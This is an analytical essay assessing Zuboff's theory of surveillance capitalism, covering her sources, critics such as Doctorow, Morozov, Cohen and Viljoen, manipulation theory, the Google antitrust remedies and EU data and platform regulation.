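Zuboff uses the term radical indifference for Big Other's way of knowing people, which is to record what they do regardless of what it means to them. If the runner stops at the same café every Saturday because her late husband loved it, the record contains a time, a place and a purchase. Her reason for stopping matters to the company only if it improves a forecast. Zuboff calls this "observation without witness" and says it produces "equivalence without equality", since the widow and a commuter who wants coffee become the same kind of entry.

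A system can be indifferent to people's feelings and still collect data about them. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, written for advertisers, about 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied offering to target advertisements this way, and a former product manager accused it of lying. Zuboff sees the document as an example of indifference because it treats teenagers' distress only as an opportunity to sell.

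She traces this outlook to B. F. Skinner, whom she knew when she was a graduate student at Harvard. Skinner showed that rewarding an animal's behaviour makes it more frequent, and that the timing of the rewards matters. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he argued that people's surroundings and past explain what they do, and that belief in an "autonomous man" inside each person keeps society from designing better surroundings. Zuboff thinks networked devices make it possible to observe and reward whole populations outside the laboratory, which Skinner could not do.

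The methods are similar. An app that hands out badges at well-chosen moments is using reinforcement, even if its designer has never read Skinner. But Zuboff oversimplifies Skinner's theory. He accepted that people have thoughts and feelings, and denied only that these are the ultimate causes of their behaviour. He also argued that people should be able to exert "countercontrol" over those who control them. Zuboff's complaint about Google and Facebook is largely that no such countercontrol exists, so Skinner would have agreed with her on this point.

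### Pentland's social physics

Zuboff treats Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the living thinker closest to Skinner. Pentland looks for mathematical regularities in how ideas and habits spread from person to person, an approach he calls "social physics". His group built badges that record who talks to whom, for how long and in what tone, but not what they say. At a bank's call centre, the badges showed that workers who talked more with their teammates got more done. The manager then let whole teams take their coffee breaks together, and the average call became shorter.

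Hafermalz lists the five principles that Zuboff draws from Skinner and Pentland:

1. Behaviour should serve the greater good.
2. Plans should replace politics.
3. Social pressure should produce harmony.
4. Scientists should put utopian designs into practice.
5. Individuality should give way to the group.

Zuboff would object to how the shared coffee break was decided rather than to the break itself, which seems harmless. A manager used a chart to settle something that workers might otherwise have argued over and won for themselves. If governments ran cities this way, citizens would have less to vote on. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to any management by statistics, whether or not workers wear badges.

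Pentland has proposed a "New Deal on Data" that would let people possess, control and delete the records about them. This fits poorly with Zuboff's portrait of him as a high priest of instrumentarian power. She replies to all such proposals that owning one's data comes too late, because the company has already turned the experience into data.

The five principles also seem to conflict with Zuboff's claim that instrumentarian power has no ideology. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that the designers may hold a doctrine but don't need anyone else to believe it. Even so, the writings of a psychologist and a professor can't show what Google's managers think. Zuboff says she is inferring the theory behind the practice, but a company that only wanted more clicks would behave in much the same way.

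Hafermalz asks whether employees could take off the badges or manipulate them. A system that doesn't register what behaviour means should be fairly easy to fool. For example, if an insurer gives a discount for steps, a customer can strap the watch that counts them to a dog.

In her later work Zuboff applies her idea of radical indifference to politics. According to Blue Labyrinths' *Zuboff's Dystopia* (2026), an essay on that work, she argues that extremist misinformation attracts unusually high engagement, so algorithms that reward engagement spread it without any political bias. This argument is easier to test than the claims about Skinner. Such indifference is also a commercial policy that a company can change, as Meta did when it introduced emergency measures against unreliable news around the 2020 election.

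### The right to the future tense

Someone who says "I will run a marathon next spring" is forming an intention as well as making a forecast, and expects to make it true. Zuboff calls the right to do this the right to the future tense. She draws on Hannah Arendt, who described the will as the mind's organ for the future, as memory is for the past, and who thought promises let people rely on one another when the future is uncertain. A company that arranges for the runner to do what it has forecast takes over some of the runner's role in deciding what to do and making it happen.

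Someone who borrows money to buy a car ordinarily promises to pay, and the lender may agree to wait if the borrower loses a job. Zuboff thinks people lose both the promise and the conversation when a device that stops a late payer's engine makes them unnecessary, an arrangement she calls the "uncontract". But lenders repossessed cars long before they could disable them, and the borrower knows exactly what has happened. The device removes a chance to negotiate, which matters, but it doesn't interfere with the borrower's ability to form intentions.

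No constitution mentions the right to the future tense that Zuboff defends. To explain why, she borrows an argument from the philosopher John Searle, who held that people write down a right only when something threatens it. Nobody has declared a right to breathe, for example. Similarly, nobody needed a "right to be forgotten" while the main record of the past was human memory, which fades on its own. The argument explains why a genuine right might have gone unstated for centuries, but it doesn't help to distinguish genuine unstated rights from invented ones. Someone could use the same argument to defend a right never to see an advertisement.

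The right also needs limits, since parents, teachers and friends all shape what people do. Zuboff distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable influence mainly by whether people are aware of it. She cites research which found that the ability to think ahead about consequences is the best protection against persuasion, and concludes that companies with an interest in changing behaviour gain from keeping people unaware. That incentive doesn't establish that companies usually do so.

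### Who knows, and who decides

Zuboff's other moral argument is about knowledge. In a 1967 dissent, US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas described privacy as an individual's choice about what to disclose, to whom and when. Zuboff calls such choices decision rights. She argues that privacy has moved from users to companies rather than disappeared, because the companies decide what to learn about their users and keep their own operations secret.

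Zuboff calls the result epistemic inequality, a growing gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. She examines it by asking "Who knows?", "Who decides who knows?" and "Who decides who decides who knows?", which concern knowledge, authority and power respectively.

Her main example is the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Years after he had resolved a foreclosure on his home, a Google search for his name still led to the notice. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that people could have such links removed. Before the ruling, Google had the knowledge and decided what others could find, on no authority but its own. Afterwards, individuals had a legal claim over knowledge of their own past, backed by democratic institutions.

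Eric Schmidt complained that the court had struck the wrong balance between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. Zuboff replies that only one right was at stake, the right to know about a person's past, and that the court was deciding who holds it. Her reply overlooks everyone else who searches. A client choosing a lawyer may have a fair interest in that lawyer's history, and the court itself allowed exceptions for people in public life, so some balancing is unavoidable.

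Zuboff's questions apply better to data that the public would never have seen. She distinguishes between two "texts". People write and read the first, which consists of their posts, searches and photographs. Companies use it to compile a "shadow text" of inferences that only they can read. A runner can look up last Saturday's route but not the company's estimate of how likely they are to buy shoes. Zuboff's 2022 paper opens by saying that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down", by which she means that both Congress and regulators allowed it.

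She also argues that these companies know so much that a standard defence of free markets doesn't apply to them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets must be free because no single mind can know enough to direct them. Zuboff says that surveillance capitalists "know too much to qualify for freedom". But Hayek was writing about the knowledge needed to run an economy, such as everyone's costs and local circumstances, and records of clicks are a small part of that. Even eBay, with all its data, spent years paying for search advertisements that brought in very little.

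### The premises, and which of them need evidence

Zuboff doesn't set out her argument formally, but it seems to need six premises:

1. Companies record a great deal of people's experience, much of it without their knowledge. (Empirical)
2. Companies use the records to change what people do, for the benefit of paying businesses. (Empirical)
3. The people affected usually don't notice the influence. (Empirical)
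4. People have a right to decide who learns about their experience. (Moral)
5. People have a right to shape their own future, and influence they can't notice violates it even if it leaves them better off. (Moral)
6. Companies have no valid permission, either from the people concerned or from the law. (Partly empirical, because it depends on what people agreed to, and partly moral, because it depends on which agreements count)

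The premises about recording, permission, and the right to decide who knows are enough to conclude that companies wrong people by taking knowledge about them. To conclude that companies also wrong people by steering their behaviour, the argument needs its remaining premises.

Reviewers have mostly attacked the premise about permission. Mikkel Flyverbom, a Danish professor of communication, objects in *Digital powers* that Zuboff's book ignores how willingly people use these services and share their data, even while saying they worry about privacy. Hafermalz uses WhatsApp to stay in touch with family across the world, and isn't convinced that it dispossesses her of her own experience.

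In her later chapter, Zuboff denies that this "privacy paradox" is a paradox. She reports that in 46 of 48 prominent American and European surveys between 2008 and 2016, substantial majorities supported more privacy and more control over their data. In a 2019 Pew survey, 81% of Americans thought the risks of data collection by companies outweighed the benefits. People use the services anyway, she says, because they have no comparable alternative and don't know what happens to their data.

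That reply succeeds against anyone who treats use as proof of consent, though people are likely to say yes when a survey offers them more privacy without mentioning what they would give up for it. The reply also doesn't refute Hafermalz's point, because a service can wrong its users in one respect and still make their lives better.

### Hidden influence

Philosophers who work on manipulation have a narrower account of what is wrong with steering people. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, share many of Zuboff's worries but find "surveillance capitalism" too big a concept "to wield surgically". They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but both are usually open.

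On their account, people are autonomous only if they can think through their choices and act on them, and can endorse their reasons as their own. Hidden influence interferes with both conditions, so they conclude that the basic harm is to the process of deciding, not the outcome. A manipulator who secretly gets someone to eat better food still harms that person in one respect, though the benefit may sometimes justify the manipulation.

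Applied to Zuboff's examples, this definition separates cases that she groups together.

| Practice | What the person can see | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| A company shuts off a late payer's engine | The threat and the reason for it | Coercion |
| An insurer offers a discount for monitored driving | The offer and the monitoring | Incentive |
| Facebook shows a voting message with friends' pictures | The message, but not the experiment | Open appeal with social pressure |
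| Facebook hides cheerful posts from someone's feed | Nothing unusual | Hidden influence |
| An advertiser reaches a teenager at a low moment | The advertisement, but not why it appeared then | Manipulation, if it happens |

Zuboff describes Facebook's voting experiment as an attempt to induce voting subliminally, but users could plainly see the message and click its button. They didn't know that Facebook was comparing them with others, which is a fair complaint about research ethics but doesn't make the message subliminal.

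Other cases fall in between. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to log off, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Drivers can read the message, but Uber doesn't tell them that the target is arbitrary or that it is relying on people's known reluctance to stop just short of a goal. Susser and colleagues accept that many drivers probably see through this.

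The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to software that learns by trial and error. Such software may show a loan advertisement at two in the morning because it gets more clicks then, even if nobody at the company decided to exploit tired people. Some philosophers therefore argue that manipulation need not be hidden and is better understood as careless influence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the other person has good reason to comply. This is very close to Zuboff's radical indifference, and it fits such software better than a definition based on covert plans. However, it also counts a lot of open salesmanship as manipulation.

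### Whether small effects are enough for power

The political scientist Robert Dahl's standard definition, from 1957, is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this test, Facebook's voting message gave it very little power over any one person, since it brought out only about one extra voter for every 260 people. But Facebook did have the power to add tens of thousands of votes to a national total, even though it could not tell which people had voted because of the message.

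A company can therefore have real power over a population even if it has almost none over each member. This supports Zuboff's fears for democracy better than her fears for the individual's will. If only one side can send the message, that side may win a close election even though nearly every voter acted as they would have anyway.

Susser and colleagues' account offers a partial defence of Zuboff's view about individuals. When hidden influence works on someone, it harms that person's decision, even if it works on only one person in 260. Even at a low success rate, a company with two billion users can affect millions. Its attempts to influence everyone else fail. Failed attempts can still be wrong, but they don't turn anyone's actions into what Zuboff calls "conditioned response".

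Zuboff's stronger claims would hold only if the effects on behaviour were much larger than the experiments have found. Her phrases "guaranteed outcomes" and "remote control of people" describe what some companies would like to sell. Hafermalz, like Doctorow, distrusts such claims, and points out that repeating them may even help the companies win advertisers. Hafermalz wanted a computer scientist to annotate Zuboff's claims about what the technology can do, and found that Zuboff turned to metaphor at the crucial moments.

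### Knowing without steering

A company can use knowledge against people without changing their behaviour. An insurer can raise a runner's premium because of a heart-rate record, and an employer can turn down an applicant because of a profile it bought. Both make decisions that affect the person without tuning, herding or conditioning them.

Strictly, this isn't instrumentarian power as Zuboff defines it, because one purpose of that power is to modify behaviour. She tends to treat the two as stages of one process and writes that unequal knowledge "produces unequal power over us". In 1989 the legal scholar Paul Schwartz made a more careful claim, which Zuboff quotes, that people become easier to control as others learn more about them. They can still be hard to control. In the advertising trials, companies that knew a great deal about their users still changed few purchases.

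Unequal knowledge isn't always wrong. A doctor knows more than a patient about the patient's illness, and most patients are glad of it. But the doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest and can lose the right to practise for breaching it. An advertising exchange has no comparable duty to the person whose data it sends out. Zuboff's question about who decides is therefore more useful than her question about who knows.

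Zuboff's claim about decision rights is the best-supported part of her moral case, and it doesn't depend on whether companies can steer people's behaviour. If a stranger reads someone's diary and puts it back, the stranger has wronged the writer, even if the writer never finds out and nothing else changes. An app that sends a user's records to unknown companies does something fairly similar, so a company can't excuse secret collection by showing that its advertisements hardly work.

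### Discipline, nudges and advertising

Zuboff repeatedly calls instrumentarian power unprecedented. The obvious comparison is with disciplinary power, which Michel Foucault described in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). His model was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and so learn to police themselves. Zuboff describes instrumentarian power as working best when people don't know they are being watched, whereas discipline depends on their knowing that they might be. Discipline also trains people to meet a norm, which instrumentarian power, in her account, does not.

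The difference is real, but some of Zuboff's examples fit Foucault's account better than her own. The insurance customers who drove more safely while monitored knew about the monitoring and adjusted to a standard, much as Foucault would have predicted. Foucault also went beyond the prison model in lectures in 1979, where he described a form of government that changes people's environment instead of reshaping them from within. This is close to what Zuboff means by herding.

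The business historian Kenneth Lipartito argues that surveillance has long been an integral part of capitalism, and that Zuboff ignores this history when she insists that surveillance capitalism is a radical break. Her idea that the technology around people is absorbing their freedom is not new either. Hafermalz finds much the same warning in Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964.

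Nudging overlaps with Zuboff's tuning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, recommend arranging choices so that people tend to choose what is good for them, without removing any option. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges manipulate. Their shorter paper contrasts nutrition labels, which help people think, with placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, which works best if people don't think about it. A "buy" button timed to a runner's endorphins works like the cafeteria but serves the seller. It can also adapt to each runner and change by the minute. Shutting off an engine isn't a nudge, because it removes an option.

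Advertising is the hardest comparison for Zuboff because her theory began with it. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the journalist Vance Packard accused advertisers of using psychology to exploit hidden weaknesses, long before they could track people's phones. Susser and colleagues illustrate what targeting can add. In their example, a doctor who puts contact details on a health website is informing people who are looking for a doctor, but a psychiatrist who advertises only to people suspected of depression, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst, is manipulating them.

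Zuboff answers the charge that this is "more of the same" by pointing to scale and structure. She argues that private companies have never before had a worldwide network that could collect so much about individuals and act on it immediately, and that changing behaviour now drives their growth. She is right that the network is new, since the advertisers Packard described could not have picked out one depressed person at three in the morning. But companies could be newly able to choose the moment and still be only modestly able to change minds, as advertisers were before. Finding out whether better timing has made much difference requires experiments.

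## Rival explanations of the business and the remedies they imply

Most of Zuboff's critics agree with her that companies record people's behaviour on an enormous scale and profit from it. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about what governments should do. The running app example shows how much the remedies would differ.

| Where the fault lies | Remedy | What would change for the running app |
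|---|---|---|
| Taking behavioural data | Abolish the practice | Its maker could not keep a record of café stops |
| Monopoly | Competition law and interoperability | Runners could switch apps without losing their routes or friends |
| Capitalism | Common or public ownership | Runners, or a city, would own the app |
| The legal rights that companies hold | New rights for users | Clicking "accept" would no longer sign the records away |
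| Effects on people outside the deal | Collective governance of data | A representative body would decide what anyone may use the routes for |

### Zuboff's case for abolition

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff argues that lawmakers are wrong to treat lost privacy, disinformation and the control of AI as separate crises, each with its own specialists, because they all come from the same trade in human behaviour. In her view, regulating that trade would mean accepting it within limits, just as a law limiting children to eight hours of factory work a day would still accept child labour. She wants democracies to end the trade and to build new public institutions and charters of rights for digital life.

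In her 2026 article, Zuboff recalls that Ursula von der Leyen gave her an award for her book in Berlin in November 2019, shortly before von der Leyen became president of the European Commission. Von der Leyen spoke of citizens "with rights and control over our own lives". The European Union has since passed several large digital laws, but Zuboff still wants surveillance capitalism abolished.

Abolition is harder to write into law than Zuboff's comparison with child labour suggests. A child labour law can set a minimum age, but a law against taking behavioural surplus has to separate the data a service needs from the data its maker merely wants, and companies would contest that distinction for each product. The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022, an American bill that Congress did not pass, avoided this difficulty by restricting how data could be used. It would have barred companies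 from targeting advertisements using personal information, apart from a person's rough location, but still let them match advertisements to the content of a page.

The best evidence for Zuboff's diagnosis is that small companies do the same thing as large ones. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, barred a little-known data broker called X-Mode from selling records of people's visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. Thousands of other companies receive data from Google's advertising auctions. All of these businesses could keep running if a government broke up Google.

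Small advertisers gain most from Meta's off-site data, so a ban might hurt a new shoe shop more than a famous brand. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO stopped using tracking for its online advertisements in 2020 and reported higher revenue in the following months, but nobody knows what it would have earned with tracking.

### Doctorow's case against monopoly

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, Doctorow reverses Zuboff's order of cause and effect. He argues that companies can spy on people as much as they do because they have few competitors and plenty of money to fight privacy laws. He also thinks that much of what looks like behaviour modification is just the effect of dominance. If nearly everyone uses one search engine, its top result will get most of the clicks, and the company needs no special insight into anyone's mind. This fits the experiments, in which platforms had large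 effects on clicks and small ones on purchases.

He has since described a three-step decline that he calls "enshittification". *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) summarises the steps: a platform first attracts users, for instance by promising to respect their privacy, then betrays them for the sake of its business customers, and finally betrays those customers too. By then users hate the service but struggle to leave.

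Zuboff says little about the last step, because in her account the platform serves its business customers. An American court found strong evidence of that step in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two of the markets that connect websites with advertisers. Montoya writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) that Google used its auction policies to overcharge publishers and to control how they priced their own advertising space. A company can do both without predicting anyone's behaviour.

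Doctorow also suggests why technology companies might exaggerate their powers. Their shares trade at about twice the price-to-earnings ratio of a mature company's, and he thinks this lasts only while investors believe the companies will soon take over some other industry. The companies may therefore boast about steering people's behaviour to impress shareholders as much as advertisers.

Some historical evidence suggests that monopoly also leads to more surveillance. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), the antitrust scholar Dina Srinivasan argues that Facebook in its early years competed with MySpace partly by promising more privacy, and backed down when users objected to tracking. In 2014, after its main rivals had declined, Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to target advertisements. But it had also gone public in 2012 and needed to show investors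 more revenue, so the loss of competitors may not be the whole explanation.

Doctorow wants to break companies up, but he also wants interoperability, which would let people use one company's service together with another's. He points out that Facebook once gave former MySpace users a program that logged in to their old accounts and fetched their messages. When Power Ventures did something similar to Facebook, with its users' permission, Facebook sued and won. If the law protected such programs, a runner could leave an app and still follow the friends who stayed.

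Zuboff answers that breaking up Google would only create several smaller companies in the same business. The behaviour of data brokers supports her view, since they compete hard with one another and treat people no better for it. But people don't choose their data brokers, so they can't punish one by leaving. Doctorow's remedy could work on a social network without affecting the companies that buy its users' records.

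Surveillance and market power can move in opposite directions. In *Surveil and Control*, a critical review of Zuboff's book, Zygmuntowski points out that Apple's tracking prompt reduced the data other companies received about iPhone users, while Apple's own advertising business and its power as a gatekeeper grew.

### Where the Google cases stand

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which wants a stronger remedy, stresses his finding that Google shared revenue with browser and phone makers only if they made it their exclusive default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta banned the exclusive deals but let Google keep paying to be the default. Google also avoided having to sell its Chrome browser, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ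 Appeal* (2026). PPC Land reports that the judgment runs for six years and requires Google to share some search data with rivals.

Both sides have appealed. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, gives Google's view that people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they're forced to". The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. They argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

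In the advertising case, the Department of Justice asked Brinkema to make Google sell its advertising exchange. It warned that rules of conduct alone would lead to "competition-by-decree", with the court supervising a company that had every incentive to resist. On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale. Montoya reports that the judge thought a break-up too complex and also considered that AI might disrupt the market. Google must connect its exchange and its software for publishers to rival products on equal terms for six years, instead of the fifteen the government wanted. Its most popular tool for buying advertisements may not favour its own exchange.

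The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". But American agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Google is appealing against the advertising ruling too, and publishers with their own claims have urged a New York judge not to delay their trial because of the appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the Commission, by contrast, thinks only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

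Neither American judgment limits what Google may record about its users. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, argues that Google's dominance itself harms privacy, so real competition might have improved it. But the remedies could also make privacy worse, because Google now has to share real-time data from its advertising products with competitors in the ad auctions and give rival search engines some of what it has learned from people's searches. Mehta required privacy safeguards for the search data, but a remedy for monopoly can still give more companies the raw material that Zuboff wants nobody to have.

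### Capitalism as the cause

The Marxist writers John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney used "surveillance capitalism" in the title of a 2014 *Monthly Review* article, in a much broader sense than Zuboff's. They argue that after the Second World War large American companies could produce more than they could profitably sell. Military spending, advertising and later finance absorbed the excess, all of which relied on information. The Pentagon paid for the network that grew into the internet, marketers built databases of consumers, and lenders kept credit records. The article appeared a year after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency obtained from technology companies.

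This history explains government surveillance, and the decades before Google, better than Zuboff's does. It is less helpful about 2001, because companies had been struggling to sell their excess goods for half a century by then, so the struggle can't explain why Google began to predict clicks when it did.

In the New Left Review, Lucas asks how Zuboff, a critic of such a powerful industry, became so popular with powerful people. Barack Obama approved of her book, although his administration had greatly expanded mass surveillance. The publisher Axel Springer gave her an award that it had previously given to Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Lucas also observes that Obama's campaigns pioneered the use of data to target voters, and that the establishment became seriously concerned about the technology companies only after the political upsets of 2016.

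Lucas traces part of the theory's appeal to Zuboff's earlier work. *The Support Economy* argues that history advances when an entrepreneur such as Josiah Wedgwood or Henry Ford discovers what individuals already want and builds a new kind of business around it. If capitalism is healthy apart from one rogue mutation, a president or a publisher can condemn the mutation without giving up anything. Lucas's history helps to explain why people liked the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

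Evgeny Morozov's criticism is more damaging. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a review in *The Baffler*, he accuses Zuboff of assuming what she should prove. She argues that companies collect so much data because an extraction imperative compels them to, but her main evidence for the imperative is that companies collect so much data. To show that surveillance capitalism is a new system with its own laws, she would have to show that these laws explain companies' behaviour better than the ordinary pursuit of profit and market power does. Zygmuntowski agrees with Morozov that she mostly avoids this comparison.

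Google lets phone makers use Android, its phone software, free of charge. Zuboff's explanation is that phones supply more behavioural surplus. A more ordinary explanation is that Google feared another company would control phones and shut out its search engine. Both explanations predict that Google would give Android away, so giving it away isn't evidence for one over the other.

The payments to Apple are more informative. Google paid about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Even if Google had deleted every search the same evening, it would have had good reason to pay a large sum, because each search is a chance to sell an advertisement. But data also matters in the ordinary explanation. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined and used them to improve its results, which made it harder for rivals to catch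 up.

A better test would be a business that brings market power without much surveillance. Zygmuntowski suggests the example of renting out computing power, which is increasingly important to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It makes other companies depend on them but gives them less reason to watch anyone's behaviour. Profit explains their enthusiasm for this business much better than an extraction imperative does.

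Zuboff can reply that "companies seek profit" would explain almost anything, and that she is describing a simplified type that helps people see a pattern. That is a reasonable defence of the term, but it doesn't support her claim that competition forces companies through every stage from recording behaviour to steering it. Her moral argument about who decides what others may know is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on why companies take the data.

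Critics who blame capitalism usually want to change who owns the platforms. Zygmuntowski thinks of users as workers and rejects Zuboff's comparison of them with raw material. For example, parents who switch on a light to take a better photograph of their baby also make the picture easier for a machine to read. He imagines a "Fairbook Co-op" that three billion users would control together, and expects the drive to monitor people to end once users are in charge. This seems optimistic, because a cooperative funded by advertising would still earn more by tracking its members, and they might vote for tracking to avoid paying a fee. A government that owned the platform could misuse the records itself, as Snowden's disclosures suggest.

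### The law that lets companies keep what they take

Zuboff often describes surveillance capitalists as working in a lawless space. The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues nearly the opposite in *Between Truth and Power* (2019). In her view, the law treats personal data as a "biopolitical public domain", a stock of raw material open to whoever collects it. Trade secrecy, contracts and laws against hacking then protect the data a company has collected. Amy Kapczynski, who reviewed both authors' books in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), thinks Zuboff concentrates too much on the power of technology and too little on the legal rules that give companies power.

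The Power Ventures case is good evidence for this view. The company had its users' permission to fetch their data, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it had broken a law against unauthorised computer access by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Facebook could therefore collect people's data and also decide who else could have it, even against those people's wishes.

American law may also hinder abolition. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use, for marketing, of records of what individual doctors prescribed. The majority held that the law violated freedom of speech. Companies would surely make the same argument against a ban on trading behavioural data. Zuboff's comparison with child labour also applies to this legal obstacle, perhaps more closely than she intended, because the Supreme Court struck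 down the first federal child labour law in 1918 and did not uphold a lasting one until 1941.

The legal explanation accounts for why companies with the same technology can do things in one country that they can't do in another, which Zuboff's economic imperatives leave out. But it doesn't explain the companies' motives, since American companies were free to exploit personal data for decades before Google used its search logs for advertising. Zuboff could accept most of Cohen's argument, because her own laws from the 1990s included the condition that rights and legislation can prevent surveillance.

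If legal entitlements are the problem, legislatures can change them. They could create rights that people can't sign away by clicking "accept", and limit trade secrecy so that outsiders can inspect how a platform uses its data. The running app's maker would then have to justify keeping the café stops, instead of leaving the runner to find out about them and object.

### What one person's data reveals about another

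A right over one's own records does not protect a person from conclusions drawn from other people's data, a gap the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen describes in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Companies want one person's data largely because they can use it to draw conclusions about others. If thousands of runners share their heart rates through an app, an insurer may learn which habits go with a healthy heart and charge more to people who lack those habits, including people who have never used the app. Those people have no say in what the runners share.

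The Cambridge Analytica scandal is an extreme example. Only about 300,000 people installed the personality quiz, but it also collected data on millions of their friends. Even if everyone who installed it had read the terms carefully and agreed, those friends would have had no part in the decision.

This also changes what data costs, as Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues show in *Too Much Data* (2022). In a simple example, Anna and Ben are twins who each value their own privacy at $100. Each twin's data would reveal 80% of what a company wants to know about the other.

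1. The company pays Anna $100, which just makes up for what she loses.
2. It can now infer 80% of Ben's information, so he has only $20 worth of privacy left to protect.
3. The company offers Ben $20, and he accepts.

The company has paid the twins $120 in total for their data, but they have lost privacy they valued at $200, so together they are $80 worse off. If the data is worth $150 to the company, it makes $30. Nobody deceived the twins, and both agreed to a price. A low price for personal data is therefore poor evidence that people don't value their privacy.

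Zuboff's argument relies heavily on companies collecting data secretly and without permission. Viljoen's theory can explain why harm would remain even if companies disclosed everything and asked everyone for consent. It also explains why some collection is worth keeping, because what one runner's data reveals about others could help a city decide where to build a path. She therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data serve the public, instead of leaving each person to accept or refuse.

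A majority might approve a use that harms a minority, or overrule someone like Ben who would rather share nothing. Individual rights like those Zuboff defends protect people better against that. The two remedies could work together, with rights that no majority can remove and a public body to decide the rest.

### Which step European rules act on

The European Union has separate rules for collecting data, for selling access to people and for steering what they do. The main law on collection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Meta first claimed that its contract with users was the legal ground for personalised advertising, and then that its legitimate interest was. After regulators and the EU's Court of Justice rejected these arguments in 2023, Meta told European users to accept personalised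 advertising or pay about €10 a month.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together, advised in April 2024 that a large platform usually can't obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same choice under the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms. Meta then agreed that from January 2026 people could choose, without paying, between fully personalised advertisements and ones that use less of their data.

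Someone who picks the second option limits what Meta may use for advertising, but Meta still records much of what they do. Facebook has to store a comment to display it, for instance, and may keep that record for other purposes the law allows. In practice these decisions affect the reuse of behavioural data more than its recording, and Zuboff thinks the data becomes surplus when it is reused.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR. Under the proposal, a record would count as personal data only for a company that could reasonably identify the person. This could matter a great deal for advertising, where companies often know people by a code instead of a name. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in February 2026.

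The Digital Services Act limits how platforms sell access to people. It prohibits them from showing advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as religion or sexual orientation, and from using profiles to target advertisements at children. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target Europeans based on their membership of LinkedIn groups, after the Commission asked whether this revealed sensitive data. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its public archive of advertisements was inadequate. Stricter rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, and Meta and Google stopped selling such advertisements in the EU. A platform may still predict which adults will buy running shoes and charge a shoe company to reach them, provided it has a legal ground for using their data.

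The same act covers some kinds of steering. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. A separate case concerns the incentive to keep people on a platform. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had broken the act with endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, because these features encourage compulsive use.

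The EU's AI Act contains a more general ban. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's proposals of November 2025 would postpone the act's duties for high-risk systems but keep the ban on manipulation.

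The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator would therefore need to show that the technique changed people's decisions, which is difficult even for a company running its own experiments. Under the act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A "buy" button that appears as a runner's endorphins rise would probably be legal, because buying an unnecessary pair of shoes does little harm.

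## AI assistants as collectors of data and channels of influence

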